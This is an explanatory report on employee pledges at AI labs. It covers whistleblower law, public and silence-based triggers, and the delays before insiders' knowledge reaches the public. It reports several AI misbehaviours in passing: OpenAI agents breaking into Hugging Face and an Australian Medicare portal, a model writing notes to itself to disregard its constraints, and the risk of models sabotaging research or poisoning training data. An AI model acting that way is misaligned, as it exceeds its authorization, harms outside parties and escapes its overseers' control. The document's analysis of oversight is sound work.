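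After an internal report, the company must update the tester every month on the status of its investigation and any actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. It does not have to tell her whether it agrees that something went wrong, or tell the rest of the staff anything. If five testers separately report the same failure, the company must update each of them monthly but does not have to tell any of them about the other four.

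Anthropic's February 2026 noncompliance policy sets out how to report suspected breaches of its safety framework. Staff may ask informal questions, but these do not start an investigation. Reporters are anonymous only if they use the hotline tool, and they should leave sensitive technical details out of their reports. Omitting them is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but it makes a report harder to check because those details are often the evidence. The board receives quarterly updates.

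Under an earlier version of the policy, reports went first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, although an employee who did not trust the officer could go to the board instead. Since this officer shares the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments, a report that an assessment was wrong would by default have gone to one of the people responsible for it. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, noted that the earlier version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies. The earlier version also seemed to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, which goes further than SB 53.

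The other signatories would not learn that the tester was right from SB 53's internal process or Anthropic's quarterly board updates. Signatories at Anthropic might read about the late safeguards in the next Risk Report, but the new model could have finished training by then. The internal process may still be worth using first, because the lab might stop the training run, and then nobody would have to walk out.

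### A regulator

Section 1107.1 also protects the tester if she goes to California's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a "federal authority". The law does not define that phrase, and LawAI warns that it may not include members of Congress. Any employee who suspects a violation of law, as opposed to a danger that breaks no rule, can go to any government agency.

Under a similar exception in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the tester's lab is endangering people without breaking any law, SB 53 would protect her from retaliation for reporting that to the attorney general, but the federal exception, as worded, would not apply. It is unclear how a court would resolve this.

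An employee could learn even less by reporting to the attorney general than by reporting to her own company, because monthly updates are required only for internal reports. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act if the lab has broken no law. Signatories would learn something only if the state took public action.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill offering broader protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. His office's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law or threatens fewer than 50 people. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who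 suffered retaliation could win their jobs back and twice the pay they had lost.

The bill has not become law. As of June 2026, its last recorded action was its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September.

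*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, that might include the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53.

Grassley's bill, if passed, would protect the tester for warning the authorities or people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not for telling the other signatories. AIWI recommends extending the protection to public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.

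### A fellow signatory at the same lab

Signatories of a pledge need to talk to one another, but the law protects those conversations much less. Section 1107.1 protects a disclosure to a colleague only if that colleague is also a covered employee and "has authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue." A billing engineer who signed the same pledge does not qualify.

Some signatories might be protected listeners. Another member of the testing team probably qualifies, as someone with authority to discover dangerous capabilities, and a manager with power over the tester qualifies whether or not the manager has signed. Suppose ten of the other 99 signatories qualify. The tester can tell those ten with some confidence, though the lab might argue that she approached them to organize a walkout and not to get the problem fixed. The walkout needs 50 people, and those ten would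 face the same restriction if they tried to tell the remaining 89.

Even if she leaves out the details and tells everyone only that the trigger has fired, anyone who has read the pledge could work out that the model failed the weapons test, that the safeguards are late and that training has begun. The more precisely the drafters define a trigger, the more confidential information a signatory gives away by confirming that it has fired. With a vague trigger she would give away less, but her colleagues would also be less sure what she meant.

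US labor law offers some protection to employees who act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for their mutual aid or protection. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven workers whom an aluminum company had fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop. Those workers were protesting their own working conditions, though, and most red lines concern danger to the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about the heat in the building, because it found that they had acted out of concern for the patients.

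Signatories could argue that they are also protecting themselves, for instance from having to take part in work they consider dangerous, but it isn't clear that this argument would succeed. The act also excludes supervisors and does not give employees a general right to share an employer's confidential business information. It is therefore more likely to protect a conversation about whether to sign a pledge, or about how the lab treats people who complain, than one about the result of a weapons test.

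The tester thus has better legal protection for telling the attorney general than for telling a friend at work. This makes sense for a law designed to get problems to someone who can correct them. Under a pledge, however, the signatories are supposed to correct the problem, and SB 53 gives them no role.

### A signatory at a rival lab

If the pledge covers several labs, signatories at other labs may need the same information, but telling them is riskier for the tester than telling colleagues at her own. A rival's employee has no authority over her and no power to investigate her lab, so section 1107.1 does not protect the disclosure. Confidentiality agreements are also largely meant to keep information from competitors.

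How much trouble she would be in depends on what she said. Information counts as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others don't know it. The method behind a new training run could easily qualify, but the mere fact that safeguards are late might not, even though a competitor would probably like to know that too. Criminal theft of trade secrets also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, which a signatory who wants her lab to stop training would normally lack. The lab could still fire her or sue her for breach of contract without proving a crime.

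The listener takes a risk too. An engineer who knowingly accepts a competitor's trade secret may become liable and could expose her employer to a lawsuit. A careful engineer might therefore refuse to hear the details she would need to judge whether the report was true.

Labor law's definition of an employee is not limited to the staff of a single company. Workers at two labs could therefore probably discuss their pay or their treatment by managers with each other, but that does not entitle them to exchange test results.

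### A journalist

A newspaper story is the only one of these disclosures that would reach all the signatories at once, but it is one of the least protected. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even if the danger is extreme and imminent.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for this protection in June 2024, in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four principles they wanted companies to accept. Under the first three, companies would stop enforcing agreements against risk-related criticism, set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organizations,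 and let employees raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth went further and asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed," as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports.

SB 53 has since provided part of what the letter asked for, including anonymous internal reporting and protected disclosures to the authorities. It has no equivalent of the fourth principle, so a tester who had waited six months for the lab to act on her report could still lose her job for talking to a newspaper.

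Employees talk to reporters anyway. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in November 2026. A story like this shows signatories that some colleagues are worried. But a pledge's trigger normally depends on a particular event, and readers cannot question an unnamed source about what she saw. If the company declines to comment, signatories who trust the reporter may act while others wait for confirmation.

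### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Sinkewicz (2026) relays in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI as saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information."

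The three dispute this. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a research organization that OpenAI had asked to audit a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access.

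Balesni's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of OpenAI. He says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

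The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had reported on the model's hard-to-read reasoning a month before they lost their jobs. In a joint letter, they wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up. They had a stake in that claim, but their colleagues did have reason to be careful. If Korbak is right, even an employee whose job includes talking to an outside auditor can be fired for how he does it. If OpenAI is right, it enforced clear rules, but the staff still don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Section 1107.1 would offer little reassurance in either case, because it does not list outside auditors among the recipients of protected disclosures.

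*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty Democratic House members asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect the company's whistleblowers.

### After she leaves

The tester could resign and speak afterward, but until 2024 this could have been very expensive at OpenAI. In May of that year the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so current employees might not have known why former colleagues had gone quiet.

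Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the Right to Warn letter, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which included a non-disparagement clause. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

This changed less for a pledge than it might seem. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it uses only public information. Confidentiality agreements separately forbid disclosing private facts, whether or not the disclosure is critical. A former OpenAI employee can now say that the company is reckless, but she still can't safely publish the test result that convinced her. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also barred frontier developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects, but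 those are again disclosures to managers, investigators and the authorities.

The tester can also honor the pledge alone by leaving without giving a reason, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos. If she quits in the week that training begins, other signatories may guess why. But people often leave AI labs for better offers or because they are tired, so colleagues who acted on that guess would be risking their jobs without knowing why she left.

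## Public events as triggers and how late they come

A pledge can spare the tester this choice if its trigger is a public event. Signatories then learn about it from a website or the news, so nobody has to leak anything or take a colleague's word for it. A signatory who emails the others a link to a published document reveals no secret, so confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law hardly apply. A public event also gives signatories something close to common knowledge.

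A public event works as a trigger only if any two signatories who check it will get the same answer. "If the lab becomes less open about safety" doesn't meet this standard, because every signatory would have to decide for herself when that had happened. A pledge could instead use "If the lab releases a model and has published no safety report for it seven days later", which anyone can check by looking at the lab's website on the eighth day.

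### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to quit and join Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out resigned and reversed the decision. The press published the count as it rose. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gave an earlier count, and employees who were still undecided could see from such stories that many colleagues had already signed.

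The board had said publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and most of the signers knew little more. They could still tell whether their condition had been met, because it concerned what the board did next. Anyone who read a newspaper could check whether the directors had resigned and Altman had returned. If the staff had instead threatened to leave unless the board had a good reason for firing him, each signer would have had to find out the reason and then guess what 746 colleagues thought of it.

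Altman was chief executive again within the week. But the letter is weaker evidence about walkouts than the 97% makes it seem. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and they expected to have jobs at Microsoft. Because the board gave in, nobody had to follow through. They also signed after the event, when they already knew how they felt about it, whereas people who make a pledge commit in advance. The letter does show that when a condition is public, almost a whole company can act on it over a weekend without access to the facts behind it.

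### Public events that a pledge could name

By late 2026, the drafters of a pledge could use at least six kinds of public event as triggers: a release without the required safety report, a weakened safety framework, a missed deadline for a promised report, the breakup of a safety team, an official finding against the lab, and the disclosure of an incident. Real examples of most of them show that whether an event counts as a trigger depends heavily on the pledge's wording.

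SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on each new model by the time of release. A missing report would be obvious, but people can argue about whether a published one is complete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes such an argument. In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then pointed out that the safety documents for OpenAI's next three major releases, in June, July and September, contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy does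 not cover loss of control.

Signatories to a pledge triggered by "a violation of SB 53" would still be waiting for a court to decide whether one had occurred. A trigger of "a major release whose safety documents give no tier for loss of control" would have been met in June, and any signatory could have confirmed it by searching the documents.

A lab can also weaken its safety framework. In its earlier framework, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

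Whether this weakened the framework overall is a matter of judgment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that their rather negative first reaction became more positive as they studied the document. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports. The old commitment had also been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. If two specialists can change their minds about the same document, a hundred signatories probably won't agree on whether a lab has "weakened" its framework, though they could agree on whether it had deleted a particular sentence.

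A trigger tied to one sentence is easy to get around, though. Anthropic has kept a public list of changes to its policy since 2023. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, and a pledge tied only to the main commitment would have missed it. A trigger that fired on any change would be worse, because it would include changes few people would want to walk out over. Anthropic put four versions into effect from February 24 to May 26, 2026, and one of them gave the company's oversight trust new powers to request outside reviews.

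Deadlines leave less room for argument. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so anyone can tell when one is late. But drafters should allow a grace period. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the extra time had made them better. It then extended the interval to six months. Under a strict trigger, signatories would have had to walk out over the three-day delay, if those outside the testing team had known about it. A pledge should also state its own deadline, because a lab can change the one in its policy.

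People can disagree about whether a safety team has been broken up. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Both sides accepted that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, so they disagreed mainly about whether this amounted to disbanding the team. Drafters could avoid the dispute with a trigger such as "no single team is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks". OpenAI employees could probably have checked that in the company directory, but outsiders could not.

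An official finding has more authority than a newspaper report, but it can take years. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, about four months after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A pledge could take effect when such a lawsuit is filed, which would be fairly quick, but signatories would then be acting on an accusation. If they waited for a judgment, the models might be obsolete by the time it came.

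Officials also have to hear about a problem before they can act. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An official finding may therefore still require an earlier leak.

Incident disclosures have become much more common. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behavior by its models, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one, an unreleased research model had written instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called the policy a step in the right direction but pointed out that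 it was internal and voluntary.

If voluntary disclosures counted as triggers, a lab that published an incident would face a walkout it could have avoided by hiding the incident. Drafters could avoid punishing honesty by making concealment the trigger, for example when the press or a government reveals an incident more than 30 days after the lab discovered it. The lab could then protect itself by publishing promptly.

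### Which SB 53 documents are public

SB 53 requires AI developers to produce documents regularly, but only some of the documents are public. The table lists the duties of large developers, and smaller ones have fewer. It follows the text of the law as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Always online, with a review at least once a year | Anyone |
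| Changed framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of a material change | Anyone |
| Transparency report on a new model | By the time of release | Anyone |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal deployment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
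| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| The state's yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | The legislature and the governor, and probably the public |

The public documents mostly cover models that a company releases, while the confidential ones cover what happens inside it. A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it never offers to outside customers. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using the model internally, but signatories can't read these summaries. They also can't tell whether a summary is late, because the company may choose its own schedule and tells only the state what it is.

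Journalists can't get incident reports through a records request because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The yearly summary will combine the incidents and leave out identifying details. If the state reports that it reviewed two incidents, signatories at five labs may all wonder whether one of them happened at their lab. If the state reviews an incident just after a summary comes out, it won't appear until the next one, about a year later.

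A company may also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, where it can do so safely. A pledge could use that description as a trigger, for instance if it showed that a lab had redacted the result of its biological weapons test.

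Few incidents have to be reported even confidentially. Under SB 53, an incident counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the Hugging Face break-in triggered none of the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

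California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations, which are not law, for wider incident reporting and for independent testing at every stage of training, development and release. The new reports would help regulators much more than signatories unless the state also makes them public.

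### Silence as a trigger

Most of the triggers described so far depend on a lab doing something that people can see. Signatories can also agree to act if the lab does not confirm a stated fact by a set date. In the biological weapons example, they could use the pledge to ask the lab to publish this sentence on the first day of every quarter: "We have not trained a stronger model while the promised safeguards were missing." If the sentence doesn't appear, the signatories act. The tester doesn't have to risk her job by speaking up, because the lab's leaders have to say whether the safeguards were in place.

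Internet companies have used silence in a similar way. A "warrant canary" is a statement that a company has not received a secret government demand for data. If the company later receives one, it may be forbidden to say so, but it can stop publishing the statement. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 included a canary about national security letters, a type of secret FBI demand. The 2015 report omitted it, and readers inferred that Reddit had received such a demand, although the company would not confirm it.

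In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be revealing. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie, and buyers know all this.

Suppose ten labs are numbered by their safety scores, from 1 to 10. Each lab knows its own score, and at first none publishes it, so the public can only assume that each lab is average, at 5.5. Labs 6 to 10 look worse than they are, so they publish their scores. The labs that are still silent now average 3, which gives labs 4 and 5 a reason to publish. The average falls to 2, so lab 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so lab 2 does. Only lab 1 has no reason to publish, but the public can work out its score because it is the only lab still silent.

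The argument is shorter for a red line because there are only two possible "scores", crossed and not crossed. A lab that has not crossed the line can show this without losing anything and will want to, so a lab that stays silent must have crossed it.

Real labs don't meet all of the conditions. A lab might have a security reason to stay silent. For example, confirming that its safeguards against biological misuse don't work yet would tell attackers when to try. If the lab therefore never comments on its safeguards, its silence isn't evidence of whether they work. Its lawyers may also object to any categorical statement. Its leaders may refuse to answer because they don't want to give a pledge power over the company, and they could easily feel this way even if they had done nothing wrong.

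Suppose signatories think there is a 5% chance the lab has crossed the line, and that a lab that has crossed it always stays silent. If a lab that has not crossed it stays silent with probability s, the chance that a silent lab has crossed it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95s).

| Chance that an innocent lab stays silent | Chance that a silent lab has crossed the line |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% |
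| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

The first row is the Grossman and Milgrom result. But if even one innocent lab in twenty would stay silent, signatories who walked out would be wrong almost half the time. That figure also depends on the initial 5% chance that the lab had crossed the line. If signatories already had good reason to suspect the lab, its silence would be much stronger evidence.

Drafters can make innocent silence rarer by asking for a yes or no without technical details. They can publish the exact sentence months ahead, so that lawyers have time to review it. They can also treat any rewording as silence, since a lab with something to hide might confirm only that no model "in production" had crossed the line. The best option is a statement that the lab has already promised to make, because the lab then can't claim that it never answers such questions, and staying silent would break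 its promise. OpenAI's missing risk tiers are an example, although its reliance on an older policy offers a fairly innocent explanation. If secrecy is necessary, an outside assessor might be able to confirm the fact without publishing the details.

A lab can also lie, which Grossman and Milgrom rule out. SB 53 makes lying riskier by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading lab, but resignations after a proven lie to its own staff could hurt it much more. The law probably also makes honest companies more cautious about what they say, so some may stay silent even when they have nothing to hide.

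SB 53 does not penalize a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A silence trigger can't catch such a mistake either, because it can only force a lab to disclose what its leaders know. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. If OpenAI had published a statement on July 1 that none of its agents had broken into outside systems that quarter, the statement would have been false, but the company apparently didn't know about the break-in yet.

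The great advantage of a regular statement over other public events is that it limits the delay. With a quarterly statement, signatories wait at most three months after the lab knowingly crosses the line, and a month and a half on average if the crossing is equally likely at any time in the quarter.

### How long the public has waited

The table shows how long it took the public to learn of each event inside a lab. The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos come from Buck Shlegeris, who used them to illustrate what insiders know before the public does.

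| Event inside the lab | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finishes the main training of GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023, at release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI has Q*, the project that led to o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024, when it released o1 | At least 10 months |
| Anthropic starts using Claude Mythos internally | Early 2026 | When it published test results | About 1 month |
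| Anthropic gives staff new rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework | February 2026 | March 24, 2026 | 24 to 51 days |
| OpenAI's agents misbehave, in most of the 19 cases it had published by October 16 | May or June 2026 | Mostly between September 16 and October 16, 2026 | About 2.5 to 5.5 months |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | 97 days |
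| OpenAI splits up its Preparedness team (disputed) | End of July 2026 | By August 18, 2026 | Under 3 weeks |

The delays for GPT-4 and o1 mattered because a pledge against training a certain kind of model is meant to stop the training. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run seven months before the public saw the model, so signatories could only have protested after the training was done. Reporters had heard of Q* by November 2023, but they could learn little from a code name about what the model could do. The shorter delay for Mythos fits Shlegeris's view that competition now speeds up releases. But Anthropic published Mythos's results without a general release, so a lab can also shorten the delay by choosing to publish.

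Anthropic never kept its reporting rules secret from its own staff, so signatories there could have used them as a trigger in February, at least three weeks before anyone outside could. If every signatory works at the same lab and nobody outside has to check the trigger, a pledge can therefore rely on announcements to all staff, which work nearly as well as public events.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it published in October as critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Late discovery and late disclosure are separate causes of delay. The Medicare breach is the best case for telling them apart because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

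Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time. Early on June 19, the agent, which was researching medical spending, broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear of the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on September 24.

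The 97 days therefore divide into three periods. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know. It then knew for 29 days before Australia did, and the agency had the email for another 14 days before the public heard anything. Four days after the government's announcement, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

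A pledge could not have shortened the first period, because nobody had found the breach yet. The best-informed signatory, someone on the security team, would have learned of it about 43 days before the public did. A trigger based on private knowledge could have come at most those 43 days sooner, less than half of the total delay, and only if that person had been willing to talk.

SB 53 would not have made the breach public sooner. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovery, by about August 27, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone confidentially to an office in California.

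The table can include only events that became public, so it makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose that half of all red-line crossings come out after three months and the other half after three years. The average delay is 19.5 months, but someone who looked one year after the events would find only the first half and conclude that the public usually learns within three months. The 2026 cases are especially likely to mislead in this way, because no event from this June can yet show a delay of more than about six months. Google kept Dragonfly secret for well over a year. A project that a lab began hiding this spring could stay secret as long and not appear in such a table until the summer of 2027, and some events will never appear.

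## What is lost when triggers are limited to public events

If a pledge relies only on public events, a crossing that never leads to the chosen event won't trigger it, and the event can trigger it when no red line has been crossed. Even an accurate trigger may come too late to matter, since the public often waited months to hear of OpenAI's incidents in 2026.

Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the risk that a measurable trigger doesn't match the thing it stands for. Suppose a farmer buys drought insurance that pays when a weather station ten miles away records too little rain. If it rains at the station but not on her farm, she loses her crop and gets nothing. If it rains on her farm but not at the station, she gets money she doesn't need. A pledge can likewise have a missed trigger, when the red line is crossed but the trigger isn't met, or a false trigger, when the trigger is met but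 the line hasn't been crossed. The farmer gains from a false trigger, but signatories may lose their jobs over one.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of crossing the red line in any year. The public event follows 40% of crossings, and it also happens in 5% of years without a crossing. These figures are invented because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

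Out of 1,000 such labs watched for a year, 100 cross the line and 900 don't. The trigger fires at 40 of the 100 and at 45 of the 900, so it is right in 40 of 85 cases, or 47%. Signatories who walked out when it fired would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the event is eight times as likely at a lab that has crossed the line.

If the drafters tighten the wording so that the event happens in only 1% of innocent years, false triggers fall from 45 to 9, and 82% of all triggers are correct (40 out of 49). But the pledge still misses 60 of the 100 crossings, because better wording can't expose a crossing that leaves no public trace. A broader trigger could catch more crossings but would also produce more false triggers. The last row of the table assumes one that fires after 80% of crossings and in 20% of innocent years.

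| Trigger | Crossings caught | Crossings missed | False triggers | Chance that a fired trigger is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 40 | 60 | 45 | 47% |
| Tighter wording | 40 | 60 | 9 | 82% |
| Broader wording | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |

How sure signatories need to be depends on how much good a justified walkout does (B) and how much harm a mistaken one does (C). If q is the chance that the trigger is right, walking out is worth it on average when qB is greater than (1 − q)C. Under the original wording, B must be at least 1.1 times C. Under the tighter wording, a walkout is worth it even if C is four times B. Under the broader wording, B must be more than twice C.

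The result also depends on how common crossings are. If only 1% of labs cross the line in a year, even the tighter trigger is right only 29% of the times it fires. Drafters who think a crossing is very unlikely need a very strict trigger or a second piece of evidence.

Signatories may also read too much into a trigger that doesn't fire. With the tighter wording, the trigger doesn't fire at 951 labs during the year, but 60 of them have crossed the line. Each of these labs therefore still has a 6.3% chance of having crossed, not much lower than the 10% that signatories started with. If half of the 40 public events also come too late for a walkout to help, the pledge catches only 20 crossings in 100 in time.

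### Which red lines lose the most

A pledge loses almost nothing by limiting its triggers to public events when the red line is itself a public act. If signatories object to releasing a model without a safety report, the release both crosses the line and triggers the pledge. A published policy change is nearly as good a trigger, although signatories can still disagree about what the new wording means.

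Conduct inside the lab is much harder to cover with public triggers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public can't properly measure the risks of internal deployment because they see so little of it. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require quarterly summaries of these risks, but the summaries are confidential. Even a published report would be hard to check without access to the models and the systems around them.

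| Red line | Likely public sign | What the pledge loses | Would a late walkout still help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without a safety report | The release | Almost nothing | Usually, unless the lab let people download the model |
| Deleting a safety commitment | The new policy | Little, if the pledge names the sentence | Yes, the lab can restore it |
| Training a stronger model after a failed safety test | Its release, if the lab releases it | Months, or the whole crossing | Partly, the lab can shelve the model |
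| Using a model internally before its safeguards are ready | A later report or an incident | Most crossings | Perhaps not, if the model has already done damage |
| Letting a safeguard lapse | Misuse that gets through | Lapses that the lab quietly repairs | Not for harm already done |
| Supplying a model for classified operations | A contract announcement, at best | Nearly everything about how the customer uses it | Only for future operations |

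Delay defeats the purpose of a pledge when the harm can't be undone. If a lab lets people download a dangerous model, it can't get the copies back. Internal deployment can do lasting harm too. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model that sabotages a lab's research could leave exploitable weaknesses in code or poisoned training data for later models. If the lab switched the model off three months later, it would still have to find the damage.

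Delay matters less when the conduct continues. Signatories who learn of a classified contract after a year can't undo past operations, but they may be able to prevent future ones. A late trigger can also deter a lab from crossing the line if its leaders expect to be caught. In the invented example, they would face a 40% chance of a walkout later, which might stop a cautious company. But leaders who believe the next three months will decide a race with a rival may accept that risk.

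### Defaults that the market can't see

People who write financial contracts have long had to decide whether a costly promise should depend on private information. In a credit default swap, a seller agrees to pay a buyer if a third party, usually a company or a government, has a "credit event", such as failing to pay a debt. The swap works much like insurance on a loan, but the buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, publishes the standard terms.

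Until 2009, a buyer who wanted payment normally had to send the seller a notice citing publicly available information that confirmed the credit event. Committees of up to 15 financial firms now decide in most cases whether a credit event has occurred. A decision takes a vote of at least 80% and binds everyone who used the standard terms. ISDA says in a question-and-answer page that the committees can consider only publicly available facts. This limit is meant to keep the process objective, predictable and quick.

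The process is fairly quick. ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review that the trade body commissioned, counted 142 questions over five years. The committees answered about 20% of them within a week and 57% within 30 days, although some took several months.

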